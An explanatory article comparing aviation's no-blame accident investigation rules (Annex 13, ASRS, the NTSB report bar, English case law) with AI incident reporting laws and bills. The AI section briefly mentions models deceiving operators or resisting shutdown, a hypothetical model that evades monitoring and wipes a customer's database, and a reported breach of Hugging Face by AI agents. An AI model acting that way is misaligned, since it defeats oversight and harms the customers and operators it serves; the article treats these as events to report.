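# No-blame safety investigation: the aviation rule and its use for AI incidents

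## What does a no-blame investigation mean in aviation?

A no-blame investigation is an inquiry into an accident or a near miss (an event that could have caused harm but did not) whose only purpose is to prevent a recurrence. It does not decide who was at fault or who must pay. Courts, regulators and employers settle those questions separately. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, has had an international rule on the purpose of investigations since 1976. People who design reporting and investigation schemes for AI incidents now cite this rule as a model.

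The rule addresses the problem that the person who can best explain an accident is very often the person whose mistake contributed to it. A controller who cleared an aircraft across an occupied runway knows how busy the shift was and which instruction was ambiguous, but has good reason to keep quiet if a prosecutor may read the answer. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines crew abandoned a take-off in low visibility at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport after spotting another airliner. According to FlightGlobal, police prosecuted three Dutch controllers in 2000 over a runway incursion at Schiphol in 1998. Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic management in Europe, cited the Delta case when it argued for legal protection of controllers. Moxon reported that the agency thought unwarranted prosecution creates a "don't get caught" culture, with few reports and little improvement.

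Total secrecy would also cause problems. Families want to know how their relatives died and may have a claim for damages, and a regulator cannot take a dangerous pilot or a defective part out of service if it never learns about them.

### The provisions of Annex 13

ICAO's rules on accidents are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. The current edition is the thirteenth, *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (ICAO, 2024). It contains Standards, which use the word "shall", and Recommended Practices, which use "should". A country may depart even from a Standard if it notifies ICAO of the difference, so how many of the rules described below apply in a given country depends on its national law.

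Under paragraph 3.1, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents and incidents, and "it is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability." ICAO defines causes as the actions, omissions, events or conditions that led to the accident, and adds that identifying them implies no fault and no administrative, civil or criminal liability. An investigator can therefore write that a captain descended too early or that a mechanic fitted the wrong bolt, and that this contributed to the accident, but leaves others to decide whether that person is to blame.

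Under paragraph 3.2, each state must set up an investigation authority that is independent of its aviation authorities and of anyone else who could interfere. One reason is that the regulator may have contributed to the accident. ICAO's template for a final report has a heading for organisations that influenced the flight, and it includes the regulatory authority among the examples. The investigators control the scope and conduct of their inquiry (5.4), and the state must give them unrestricted access to all evidence without delay (5.4.3).

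Paragraph 5.4.1 keeps the investigation separate from "any judicial or administrative proceedings to apportion blame or liability". It does not forbid those proceedings, so police may investigate the same crash and prosecutors may bring charges. ICAO suggests that each side use its own experts, and expects the two to coordinate at the crash site and in gathering facts. The notes to paragraph 5.10 cover cases in which a court and the investigators both want the flight recorder. A court official can carry it to the laboratory, so that the court keeps custody and the investigators still get their data.

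Paragraph 5.12 protects the records on which candour depends:

- cockpit voice and image recordings, and their transcripts
- statements that people gave to the investigators
- communications between those operating the aircraft
- medical and private information
- air traffic control recordings
- the investigators' own analysis and opinions
- the draft report

A state may not release these records for any other purpose unless a designated "competent authority", which may be a court, decides that the benefit of disclosure outweighs the likely harm to this and future investigations. ICAO calls this the balancing test and sets out the steps in Appendix 2. When someone requests a record for a criminal, civil, administrative or disciplinary case, the authority must first find that the record is necessary to establish a material fact in the case. If it is, the authority considers why the record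 exists, what the requester wants it for, whom disclosure would hurt, and whether a summary or an anonymised version would be enough. It also considers whether the record reasonably points to gross negligence, wilful misconduct or criminal intent. A state may instead run the test once for a whole category of records and write the result into law. A judge can therefore obtain a pilot's statement to investigators, though not easily. Under 5.12.5, states must also keep cockpit audio from public release.

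The protection has limits that matter to victims. The list of protected records does not include the wreckage, the airline's maintenance records or the raw readings of the flight data recorder, although a state may add more records. Requests for a document held by the investigators go to its original source where possible (5.12.4), so a lawyer who wants a maintenance log asks the airline for it. The final report is not protected under 5.12, and the investigating state must publish it as soon as possible, within twelve months if it can (6.5).

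ICAO built up these rules slowly. It gave some records privileged status in 1976, separated investigations from judicial proceedings in 1994, and added the Standard on an independent authority, along with Appendix 2, in 2016. In March 2026 it adopted another amendment, after accidents linked to suspected unlawful interference raised doubts about whether investigators could finish their work. Some states had ended investigations early or handed them over entirely to other organisations. The amendment, which applies from November 2028, reinforces the right of access to evidence. New guidance suggests that a state with a conflict of interest delegate the inquiry or invite outside observers.

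### Three separations

Aviation separates learning from punishment in three ways, and a country can have any one of them without the others.

In a separate investigation, a body with no power to punish investigates the accident to prevent future ones, while other bodies decide fault. Annex 13's rules are firmest on this separation, with binding Standards on purpose, independence and parallel proceedings.

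The balancing test restricts the use of investigators' records, but ICAO only recommends that states consider limiting the use of the published final report. A state might hold a separate inquiry to determine blame, let courts use the factual part of the report but not its analysis and conclusions, or exclude the whole report from proceedings about blame or liability. The United States has its own evidentiary bar, a rule that keeps certain documents out of evidence in certain kinds of legal case. It excludes the accident reports of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) from damages suits.

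Reporter protection is a promise to people who come forward, usually a safe harbor that spares them some penalty or liability if they meet set conditions. Annex 13 has little on this because it mostly governs events that an authority has already decided to investigate.

A pilot can lose a licence over an error even if the employer's accident report is inadmissible in a damages suit over the same error. A promise of leniency from the regulator does not prevent a lawsuit against the pilot.

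### Protecting the people who report: ASRS

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is a confidential US scheme for reporting hazards and mistakes. It began after the investigation of a 1974 airline crash revealed a lack of information sharing, according to *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from AOPA, the US aircraft owners' and pilots' association. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, runs the wider programme, but pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send their reports to NASA, the space agency, which has no power to punish them. The FAA chose this arrangement because a third party could guarantee anonymity, which would increase the flow of information, according to *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA circular that sets the programme's terms.

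Each report form has a strip with the reporter's identity. NASA may use it to ask follow-up questions. It then stamps the strip with the time, returns it as a receipt and keeps no copy. Analysts delete anything else that could identify anyone, and they alert the FAA to urgent hazards without identifying anyone. NASA does not let its analysts work for the FAA or an airline at the same time.

The reporter gets two protections. First, a federal regulation bars the FAA from using the report, or anything derived from it, in enforcement action. Second, if the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, it may still formally find that the pilot broke the rules, but it will not fine a pilot who qualifies for a waiver or suspend their certificate. To qualify, the pilot must prove that they sent the report to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known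 about it. The violation must also have been inadvertent, and the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or events that reveal a lack of competence. NASA forwards accident reports to the NTSB and the FAA, and reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, with the reporter's identity attached.

The FAA calls the arrangement "limited immunity". The waiver covers only the FAA's own penalties, not lawsuits or action by employers. It is also a policy set out in a circular, which lacks the force of law, whereas the ban on using reports is a regulation. Because accidents are excluded, ASRS deals mainly with events in which nobody has an injury to sue over, so the reporter's candour rarely conflicts with a victim's claim.

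### Just culture

A no-blame investigation does not prevent criminal prosecution, and neither Annex 13 nor ASRS protects everyone who makes a mistake from punishment. After a runway collision at Milan's Linate airport in October 2001, a controller and three administrators received long prison sentences, which FlightGlobal wrote "smacked of scapegoating".

Safety specialists grew uneasy with the phrase "no-blame". The psychologist James Reason criticised no-blame cultures in his foreword to GAIN Working Group E's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide by an international group from airlines, air traffic services and regulators. He thought those of the 1990s were better than the punitive cultures they replaced, but that they failed to confront people who wilfully and repeatedly did dangerous things and had no proper way of telling culpable acts from blameless ones.

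Just culture is an attempt to settle, before anything happens, which acts will be punished. An organisation with a just culture punishes gross negligence and deliberate violations but not honest mistakes. The guide's substitution test for individual cases is whether someone else with comparable training and experience, faced with the same events in real time, would probably have behaved the same way. If so, blame serves no purpose. Another test is whether the person knowingly did something that an average operator would recognise as making a serious error more likely, such as working under the influence of a drug.

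GAIN Working Group E described one policy that disciplines employees who knowingly take an unjustifiable risk, but not those who should have seen a risk and didn't. Not every employer or court would excuse the employees who missed the risk. Reason's impression was that organisations that had tried such schemes judged only about 10 per cent of the contributing acts culpable, so most people could report without fear.

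### Does protection bring in more reports?

Denmark is the best case to check because people who reported there lost their confidentiality and later regained it by law. In 1997 the country's freedom of information act forced the aviation regulator to disclose the contents of occurrence reports. According to the regulator's account in Christensen's *Learning from Incidents* (2007), airlines protested, accident investigators stopped passing on supplementary information, and by 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level.

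Denmark's parliament changed the law unanimously in 2001, and the new system started that August. Reporting is now mandatory, and anyone who fails to report can be fined. Reports are confidential, and leaking one is an offence. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) explains that the authorities may not prosecute or discipline a person on the basis of a report filed within 72 hours, unless the event was an accident or involved sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. An employer may still retrain a controller or take one off duty, but only to ensure competence, not as punishment.

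Naviair, the company that runs Danish air traffic control, went from about 15 reports a year to more than 900 in the first year of the new system. A guide by GAIN Working Group E puts the first-year total at 980. That 65-fold rise probably compares different kinds of report. The guide's separate figures for losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, show a like-for-like rise of about threefold, from 15 to between 40 and 50. The 15 appears to be the same figure in both comparisons. If so, the old system recorded little except losses of separation, while the new one also took in technical faults and small deviations from procedure.

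National figures fit the more modest reading. Denmark's paper for an ICAO conference, *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), describes the first two years of its reporting system. Reports of operational occurrences in flight had risen by more than 75 per cent. The regulator received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002, about 24 per cent of them from air traffic control. Christensen gave a similar average of about 3,700 a year up to March 2007.

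It is harder to establish how much of the increase came from protection. The law made reporting compulsory at the same time as it made it safe. Naviair also ran a briefing campaign, introduced electronic forms and hired a team of investigators who answered each reporter. A before-and-after count cannot separate the effects of these changes. The earlier collapse, when reports halved, is in one respect better evidence, because Christensen blamed it on a single change, disclosure. Together, the two episodes are good evidence that fear of exposure suppresses reporting, but they don't reliably show how large the effect is.

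ASRS shows that a voluntary scheme can also attract heavy use. Its newsletter, NASA's *CALLBACK*, reported more than 10,000 reports a month and over 2.3 million in total. However, there is no comparable count of how many reports it would receive without the waiver, and AOPA acknowledges that pilots often file to obtain it.

### Why more reports need not mean fewer accidents

The number of reports depends on how many hazards there are and how willing people are to report them, and the total alone doesn't show how much each contributes. The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF) runs a reporting programme for US operators. In its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025), monthly reports fell from 210 in January to 146 in June, while regulatory violations fell from six to none. The foundation could attribute the drop to the season, safer flying or lower participation. AIN (2025), a trade news outlet,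 leaned towards lower participation because reports to ASRS had stayed high.

Reports also vary greatly in usefulness. Traficom, the Finnish regulator, says in its guidance *Reporting culture* that most reports in a healthy reporting culture concern minor occurrences. NASA warns in its *ASRS Database Online* that it does not verify the reports it receives. A reporting scheme can therefore grow for years without anyone learning much from it if nobody analyses the reports and acts on them.

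Denmark came closer than most to showing that incident reports lead to action and then to fewer accidents. Its regulator noticed a pattern of runway incursions, in which an aircraft is on a runway where it should not be, and ran a safety campaign in autumn 2002. Analysis traced the problem mainly to leisure flying at a single airport with a complicated layout and many training flights. According to Christensen, Danish private aviation had 23 reported incursions in 2002, 52 in 2003, and 31, 18 and 9 in the next three years. The jump in 2003 may well have come from pilots who had just heard about the campaign and started to report. The later fall is more likely to be real, because overall reporting continued, but it is a fall in reported incursions, not in accidents.

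## What does US law keep out of court after an air accident?

US law keeps only the NTSB's final accident report out of court, and only in lawsuits for damages. A jury can still hear most of the facts that investigators gather. The NTSB determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, but it does not write safety rules.

### The words of the bar

Under section 1154(b) of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, no part of a Board report about an accident or its investigation "may be admitted into evidence or used in a civil action for damages" that results from a matter mentioned in the report.

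"No part" leaves no obvious room for admitting a factual chapter and cutting the conclusions. "A report of the Board" means the final report adopted by the Board's five members, not an investigator's own write-up. "Admitted into evidence or used" bars lawyers from relying on the report in a written motion as well as from showing it to the jury. "Civil action for damages" limits the bar to suits for money, so it does not cover prosecutions or the FAA's proceedings against airlines and pilots.

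Congress passed the first version in *An Act To amend the Air Commerce Act of 1926* (1934). The Secretary of Commerce, who then investigated air accidents, had to publish a statement of probable cause whenever an accident killed or seriously injured someone. In return, neither the statement nor the investigation report could be used as evidence in "any suit or action" arising from the accident, whether or not it was for damages. Witnesses had to answer questions even if the answers might incriminate them, but if they claimed the privilege against self-incrimination before answering, the government could not prosecute or penalise them over the matter, except for perjury. Section 1154(b) gives witnesses no such immunity.

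Later versions were narrower. In *Ritts v. American Overseas Airlines* (1947), a federal judge in New York read the wording at the time as excluding only the official boards' reports, not witness testimony. By 1958 the bar applied only to suits for damages. Congress repeated the bar in the 1974 law that made the NTSB an independent agency, and gave it its present wording in 1994. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Scope of permissible testimony*, a similar bar covers the reports of the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial chemical accidents.

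The usual justifications for the bar concern juries and the NTSB's workload more than witnesses' candour. A 1974 Senate report expressed a strong desire to keep the Board "free of the entanglement of such suits", and an appeals court wrote in 1951 that the court and jury should reach their verdict uninfluenced by the Board's findings. Annex 13 protects witness statements so that people will talk to investigators. Section 1154(b) gives a mechanic who talks to the NTSB much less protection, because an investigator can put the answer in a factual report, which the bar does not cover.

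### Two kinds of report

The NTSB's rules on staff testimony (*Testimony of Board Employees*, 49 CFR Part 835, 2011) distinguish two kinds of report. A "Board accident report" contains the Board's determinations, including the probable cause, and is inadmissible in a damages suit. A "factual accident report" contains the results of an investigator's work, and the NTSB does not object to its use in court. In a major investigation, groups of specialists study different aspects of the accident, and the NTSB employee who chairs each group writes a factual report.

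The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained where this distinction came from in *Chiron Corporation v. National Transportation Safety Board* (1999). Some early courts wrongly treated investigators' reports as reports of the Board, then made an exception to the statute so that victims could use the investigators' facts. In 1975 the NTSB amended its rules to make clear that an investigator's report is not a report of the Board. Victims could then use the facts without an exception, and the D.C. Circuit concluded that the bar on the Board's report should be absolute.

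Part 835 limits staff testimony in much the same way. An investigator may describe the position of a switch in the wreckage but may not give an opinion on why the aircraft crashed. In a damages suit, the investigator testifies by deposition (sworn questioning outside court) or in writing, and only once per accident, however many suits follow. A lawyer who wants the testimony must show that the information is not reasonably available elsewhere and must normally wait until the factual report is public. Investigators may consult their own factual report while testifying, but not the Board's report. Former employees may testify in court, with the same limits on what they can discuss.

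### How courts have applied the line

In July 1989 United Airlines Flight 232 lost all hydraulic power after a fan disk in one engine broke apart. It crashed during an emergency landing at Sioux City, Iowa, and 112 of the 296 people on board died. The plaintiffs wanted to show the jury the NTSB's final report. General Electric, which made the engine, asked the judge to exclude all of it.

A 1989 ruling by a federal court in Colorado supported the plaintiffs. It held that an NTSB report was admissible except for its conclusions on probable cause. In *In Re Air Crash Disaster at Sioux City, Iowa* (1991), Judge Conlon declined to follow that ruling and excluded the whole report. The Colorado court had relied on an earlier case about investigators' testimony, which had long been subject to looser rules than reports. She also considered how much the jury would hear if only the probable cause finding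 were excluded. That finding took up one paragraph of a 123-page report, and the Supreme Court had already held that the "factual findings" of a government report can include opinions and conclusions. The jury could therefore have heard the NTSB's view on almost every disputed point.

In *Olympic Air, Inc. et al v. Helicopter Technology Company et al*, a 2022 case, the defendant wanted to use the NTSB's report. One of a helicopter's five rotor blades had failed in flight, and the manufacturer, Helicopter Technology Company, asked for judgment without a trial. It cited the NTSB's statement that signs of the defect had appeared early enough for the required inspections to detect them, which suggested that the pilot was at fault. The company argued that it was relying on facts and had not cited the probable cause. Judge Lasnik called the statement "an educated opinion, not a fact", but added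 that the difference did not matter because the statute covers any part of the report. He struck out the report and two paragraphs of an expert declaration by the company's president. The company had offered to delete only the references to the NTSB, but the judge found that the paragraphs drew on the report's conclusions. His order did not apply to the NTSB's separate metallurgical report.

In *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*, the law firm Schnader concluded from Olympic Air that when the NTSB puts its facts and its probable cause in one document, litigants in effect can't use the facts in court. That could be a serious problem in some cases, but Olympic Air is a poor example because the judge noted that the NTSB's website linked to a separate factual report.

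Trial courts still differ on what to admit. *The Admissibility of Factual Portions of NTSB Reports in Air Crash Litigation* (Armstrong, 2024) describes a 2020 ruling in Alaska, *Specter v. Texas Turbine Conversions*. The NTSB had attributed the crash to the pilot's decision to take off on a dark night, and again the defendants wanted the report admitted. Judge Burgess excluded the analysis and the probable cause but admitted the "Factual Information" section of the final report, partly because the jury might not be able to get the information elsewhere. This is hard to reconcile with the words "no part". The parties had also agreed that some of the factual material was admissible, so the ruling is a weak precedent for a case in which one side objects to all such material.

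### What a family's lawyer can use

Suppose an airliner crashes after an engine failure, and a passenger's family sues the airline and the engine maker. The table shows how the statute, Part 835 and the stricter reading in the Sioux City and Olympic Air cases apply to this lawsuit.

| Material | Can the lawyer use it in the damages suit? |
|---|---|
| The NTSB's final report, including the probable cause | No |
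| Factual reports by the group chairmen | Generally yes, if relevant and trustworthy |
| Photographs, wreckage diagrams and flight-path data from the NTSB's public files | Generally yes |
| An investigator's account of what they saw | Yes, by deposition or in writing, if the information is not reasonably available elsewhere |
| An investigator's opinion on the cause | No |
| The opinion of an expert hired by the family | Yes, but the expert may not rely on the final report |
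| Cockpit voice recording | Published parts of the transcript, yes; the recording itself only if the judge finds it necessary for a fair trial, and then under seal |
| The airline's maintenance records and the engine maker's documents | Yes, through the ordinary exchange of evidence between the parties |

If the NTSB's final report concludes that the airline's mechanics missed a visible crack, the family's lawyer cannot read that conclusion to the jury. The lawyer can still obtain the inspection records, question the mechanics under oath and submit the factual report that describes the crack. The family has to pay a metallurgist to testify that a competent inspector would have seen the crack, because it cannot use the NTSB's opinion, which is authoritative and free. With this evidence, the jury may well reach the same conclusion as the NTSB without hearing it.

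### What the bar leaves open

The family can still sue despite the bar, which does not limit the damages. The FAA can act against the airline or a mechanic, and prosecutors can bring charges. Section 1154(b) does not exclude the report from a criminal trial, though other rules of evidence might. NTSB employees may testify in criminal cases if the agency's General Counsel approves, but only about facts.

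Under 49 U.S.C. 1131, the NTSB's investigation has priority over those of other federal agencies unless the Attorney General, after consulting the NTSB's chair, determines that circumstances reasonably indicate an intentional criminal act. In that case, the NTSB must hand priority to the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), but it may continue its own inquiry. Suspected negligence, however serious, does not trigger the handover, though prosecutors can investigate it alongside the NTSB.

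### Companies take part and victims do not

The NTSB has about 400 employees and investigates about 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year, plus about 500 accidents in other kinds of transport, according to the NTSB's *The Party System*. To supplement its staff, it invites outside organisations to join an investigation as "parties". These are typically the airline, the aircraft manufacturer and others whose products or employees were involved in the accident. The FAA is a party by law, and the NTSB chooses the rest.

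Parties supply technical staff who help collect and document the facts. Under the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, they may not withhold relevant information from the agency, and each representative certifies that they are not there to prepare for litigation. Lawyers, insurers and claimants' representatives may not take part. The parties can propose findings, but the NTSB's staff do the analysis alone.

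The companies that take part in an NTSB investigation are often the ones that the families will sue. Salon (1999), an online magazine, complained that those with the largest potential liabilities were helping to determine the cause. Jim Hall, then the NTSB's chairman, was concerned enough about conflicts of interest to commission a study from RAND, a think-tank. Victims have also gone to court to seek access to investigations. In *Thomas Brooks Chartered v. James Burnett* (1990), the 10th Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed an order that would have let a dead person's representative observe the NTSB's investigation of the aircraft's manufacturer.

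The NTSB's main reason for including manufacturers in its investigations is that the people who designed a part usually know most about how it fails. A manufacturer that participates can also start to correct a defect before the final report comes out. The D.C. Circuit accepted this reasoning and observed that victims can offer neither benefit. That is probably true of most passengers, but it does not explain why an independent engineer chosen by the families could not watch.

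The evidentiary bar deals with only part of the conflict. It prevents a manufacturer that helped with an investigation from showing a jury a favourable official conclusion. But the factual reports, which the parties help to prepare and check for accuracy, are admissible, so a family may depend on evidence that the defendant helped to compile. There are some safeguards, since the NTSB's group chairman has the final say over each factual report, and an airline and a manufacturer often have opposing interests.

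The Chiron case arose from a 1996 cargo fire that destroyed a Federal Express plane after an emergency landing. Investigators suspected a DNA synthesizer on board. The synthesizer's owner and manufacturer joined the investigation as parties but could not persuade the investigators to pursue other explanations. They asked the NTSB for the cargo list so that they could look for another cause, and sued when it refused. The D.C. Circuit held that party status gave them no right to the list. It also dismissed their fear that the final report would hurt them in Federal Express's lawsuit, because the report was inadmissible there.

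The NTSB has less leverage over a company when it needs that company's knowledge. In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a Boeing 737 Max 9 near Portland, Oregon. That June a Boeing executive told journalists non-public details of the investigation and speculated about the causes. The NTSB's *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (2024) announced that Boeing would remain a party to the investigation but lose access to the information it produced. The agency also said it would subpoena Boeing to appear at an August hearing, where the company would not be allowed to question other participants.

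The NTSB (2024) told Boeing's chief executive in a letter that this was its second warning of the year and that it had considered removing the company from the investigation. It objected in particular to Boeing portraying the investigation as a search for the individual responsible for the door plug work. ABC News' *US sanctions Boeing for sharing information about 737 Max 9 investigation* noted that the NTSB could not fine Boeing and may have kept it in the investigation because of its employees' expertise.

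The NTSB also reported the disclosures to the Justice Department, which was already investigating Boeing over an agreement that had let the company avoid prosecution. Although the NTSB does not assign blame for accidents, it can still report a company for breaking the rules of an investigation.

### England admits the report

England follows the same international rule on the purpose of investigations but lets courts read the investigation reports. In May 2011 a 1940 Tiger Moth biplane crashed in Dorset, killing the passenger, Orlando Rogers, and seriously injuring the pilot, Scott Hoyle. Rogers's mother and sister sued Hoyle, alleging he had attempted a loop too low and without enough training. Hoyle denied attempting a loop and said the rudder pedals had jammed. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), the British counterpart of the NTSB's aviation investigators, had published a report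 that supported much of the family's account. It included eyewitness descriptions of a loop and evidence that Hoyle had left out several crucial steps when asked how to recover from a spin.

Hoyle asked the High Court to exclude the AAIB's report. His lawyer argued that the general law of evidence made it inadmissible, but not that the rules on accident investigations did. Mr Justice Leggatt rejected that argument in *Rogers & Anor v Hoyle* (2013). He reasoned that anyone who wanted to know what had caused the accident would find the AAIB's views relevant, and that a judge could decide how much weight to give them.

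The Court of Appeal agreed in *Scott Hoyle v Julia Mary Rogers and Another* (2014), usually called *Rogers v Hoyle*. Findings by another court are generally inadmissible in an English civil case, because the trial judge must decide the facts independently. The appeal judges held that this rule did not cover the AAIB's report, because it contained facts and expert opinion. *Court of Appeal clarifies law on expert evidence* (Sheehan, 2014) explains that the trial judge should disregard any opinion in the report on matters that needed no expertise. The report does not bind the judge or shift the burden of proof.

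The Department for Transport and the International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, had warned that witnesses would be less open with investigators if courts could use the reports. The judges were not persuaded. According to HFW's *Landmark English Court of Appeal decision upholds admissibility of accident investigation reports* (2014), they noted that litigants already used published reports to build their cases, with no apparent harm to the AAIB's work, and thought that many families would struggle to pay for independent evidence.

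England shows that a country can run no-blame investigations without barring the final report from evidence. It is weaker evidence that such a bar makes no difference to how candid witnesses are, because the court was predicting their behaviour and the AAIB can compel answers, though it rarely needs to. England also applies Annex 13's balancing test to witness statements and cockpit recordings, so the AAIB may release them for a lawsuit only if a court orders it. British rules on marine accidents do exclude the final report, so comparing how freely witnesses talk to air and marine investigators would be more informative than the court's prediction.

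The American concern about juries also applies less in England, where a judge now decides a case like Hoyle's and must give reasons. Leggatt observed that many exclusionary rules date from when juries decided civil cases and lawyers feared that they would give some evidence too much weight. An American jury might simply adopt the government's conclusion. The bar on the final report is therefore easier to defend as a way to keep an official opinion from deciding a lawsuit than as a way to get witnesses to talk. Protecting witnesses' statements probably does more to encourage candour.

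## Which AI incident laws and proposals separate learning from enforcement?

Governments that require AI companies to report incidents usually send the reports to an authority that can penalise the company, or that may pass them to one that can. One bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would keep a developer's own report out of court. None of the reporting laws and bills creates an AI counterpart to the NTSB, although researchers have proposed one and a separate bill would set up a review board.

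Many countries have no reporting rule. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) lists 105 entries on serious incident reporting, 78 of which record that no rule exists. Australia and the United Kingdom each have more than 40 provisions across the four areas of AI governance the paper covers, but only two on serious incidents.

California and the European Union have gone further. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, defined by how much computing power they used to train a model. Article 73 of the EU AI Act (2024) applies to providers of "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in courts or school admissions. The EU has postponed its high-risk obligations to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system (Gardhouse, Oueslati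 and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). Article 73 relies on the same high-risk category, so it will probably have little practical effect until those obligations apply.

In the US Congress, Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) in June 2026, and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026, H.R. 9925) in July. Neither is law, and both will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. In August, the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) announced a voluntary industry scheme called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE).

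| Instrument | Who receives the report, and how soon? | Can the recipient penalise the developer? | Can a court use the report? | Who investigates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | California's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | No, but the state Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation | Yes, under the ordinary rules of evidence | SB 53 names no investigator |
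| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk duties postponed) | National market surveillance authorities, within 2, 10 or 15 days | Yes, administrative fines back the duty | Yes, the Act does not exclude it | The provider itself |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | The Commerce Secretary, within 7 days | Yes, up to $2 million per violation per day, but only for breaking the reporting rules | Not against the developer, except to enforce the reporting rules | No independent body; the Secretary can investigate compliance |
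| FRONTIER Act (bill) | A new Under Secretary of Commerce, within 72 hours, and state attorneys general who opt in | The federal and state attorneys general can sue for up to $1 million per violation per day | Yes, the bill does not exclude it | The Under Secretary can order an outside assessment of the largest developers |
| SAFE (voluntary proposal) | The exchange, within four business days | No | Yes, a private scheme cannot exclude it | Participants, through a collaborative analysis |

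### A bar that covers the company's own report

Under H.R. 9477, the Commerce Secretary would designate the developers and models that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. A designated developer would have to report an event within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that a reportable event had occurred. The Secretary would set a shorter deadline for imminent or ongoing risks of serious harm. Reportable events include the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and a model's attempts to deceive its operators or resist shutdown. A developer would also have to report some dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to give substantial help with building a biological weapon, even if no one had misused them. The bill's near-miss clause covers only serious events that were likely to happen and that only luck or an outsider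 prevented, not those that the developer's own safeguards stopped.

The bill exempts reports from freedom of information requests, which would keep them from journalists and competitors but would not by itself keep them out of court. Under Section 2(d)(4), neither a report nor material created solely to prepare it may be "received in evidence, subjected to discovery, or otherwise used" in a civil, criminal or administrative case against the developer that filed the report. Federal, state and local governments also may not use the submitted information to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it.

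There are three exceptions. The Secretary may use a report to check and enforce compliance with the reporting rules, so a report that omits known facts can itself prove a violation. Any agency may use the information to respond to a risk to national security or public safety. A developer remains liable for the incident if someone can prove the case with independently obtained information.

Suppose a model evades its developer's monitoring and wipes a customer's database, and the developer reports that an engineer had switched off an alarm. The customer could not obtain the report or show it to a jury. But reporting the fact would not protect other evidence of it, so the customer could still demand the alarm's logs and question the engineer under oath, and might prove the same fact that way.

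H.R. 9477 excludes the company's own account, whereas 49 U.S.C. 1154(b) excludes the NTSB's report. The bill's closest parallels in aviation are therefore Annex 13's protection of witness statements and the FAA's ban on using ASRS reports for enforcement. The bill protects more than either, with no balancing test and no exception for deaths, gross negligence or deliberate violations.

However, the bill protects the developer but, on a natural reading, not the engineer, whereas aviation schemes protect the individual who speaks up. A prosecutor could argue that the bar does not apply to a case against the employee whose mistake the report describes. The words "sole purpose" leave another gap, because engineers usually write up a failure to fix it. If the write-up also feeds into the report to Commerce, it has two purposes, so a plaintiff could probably obtain it. A cautious company lawyer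 might then advise engineers to put less in writing.

H.R. 9477 has an evidentiary bar and a form of protection for companies that report, but it does not provide for a separate investigation. The reports go to the Commerce Secretary, who, unlike NASA, can fine the companies that submit them.

### Confidentiality without a bar

SB 53 separates the recipient of reports from the enforcer. The Office of Emergency Services receives reports, and only the Attorney General can sue over a failure to report. But the separation is limited, because either office may pass reports to other state agencies or the federal government, and the reports carry the reporter's name, unlike ASRS reports. SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law but does not exclude them from evidence. A plaintiff who cannot get a report from the state could ask the developer for its copy.

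SB 53 also forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who raise safety concerns. Unlike the safe harbor that ASRS offers, this protection does not spare anyone a penalty for their own mistake. SB 53 adopts none of the three aviation separations in full.

California may also receive few reports. SB 53 counts stolen weights or a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. California officials said the 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fell below the state's threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief by Zaheed Kara of the research organisation GovAI.

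The FRONTIER Act would drop the injury requirement for both. A developer would have 72 hours to report after learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. If it discovered an incident that posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. The public could also report incidents.

Section 4(g)(3) requires the Under Secretary to limit access to the reports to staff who need to know, but it doesn't address whether the reports can be used as evidence. The bill's exemption from freedom of information requests covers outside assessors' reports, so incident reports could be withheld only under general exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets. State attorneys general who opt in would receive the incident reports and could sue developers for violating the bill's reporting rules. The bill would not stop them from also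 using the reports in cases under their own consumer protection laws.

A report could also lead to more than a fine, because the Commerce Secretary, to whom the Under Secretary answers, could suspend the development or use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Some official needs the power to act on an urgent warning, though ASRS alerts do not name the reporter. The FRONTIER Act adopts none of the three separations. Its main provision for shared learning is an annual report to Congress and the President, starting in 2028, containing anonymised, aggregated incident information.

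Both bills would send reports to the Commerce Department, and some events, such as a theft of model weights, would be reportable under both. A court could use the report filed under the FRONTIER Act but not the one filed under H.R. 9477, even if their contents were identical. H.R. 9477 would also leave California's reporting duty under SB 53 in place, and would not protect the copy sent to the state. The FRONTIER Act would probably displace that duty, because it would prohibit states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers to report incidents. H.R. 9477's bar on court use would do little to protect a developer unless Congress extended it to every mandatory report of the same event.

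### Early warning and accountability in the EU

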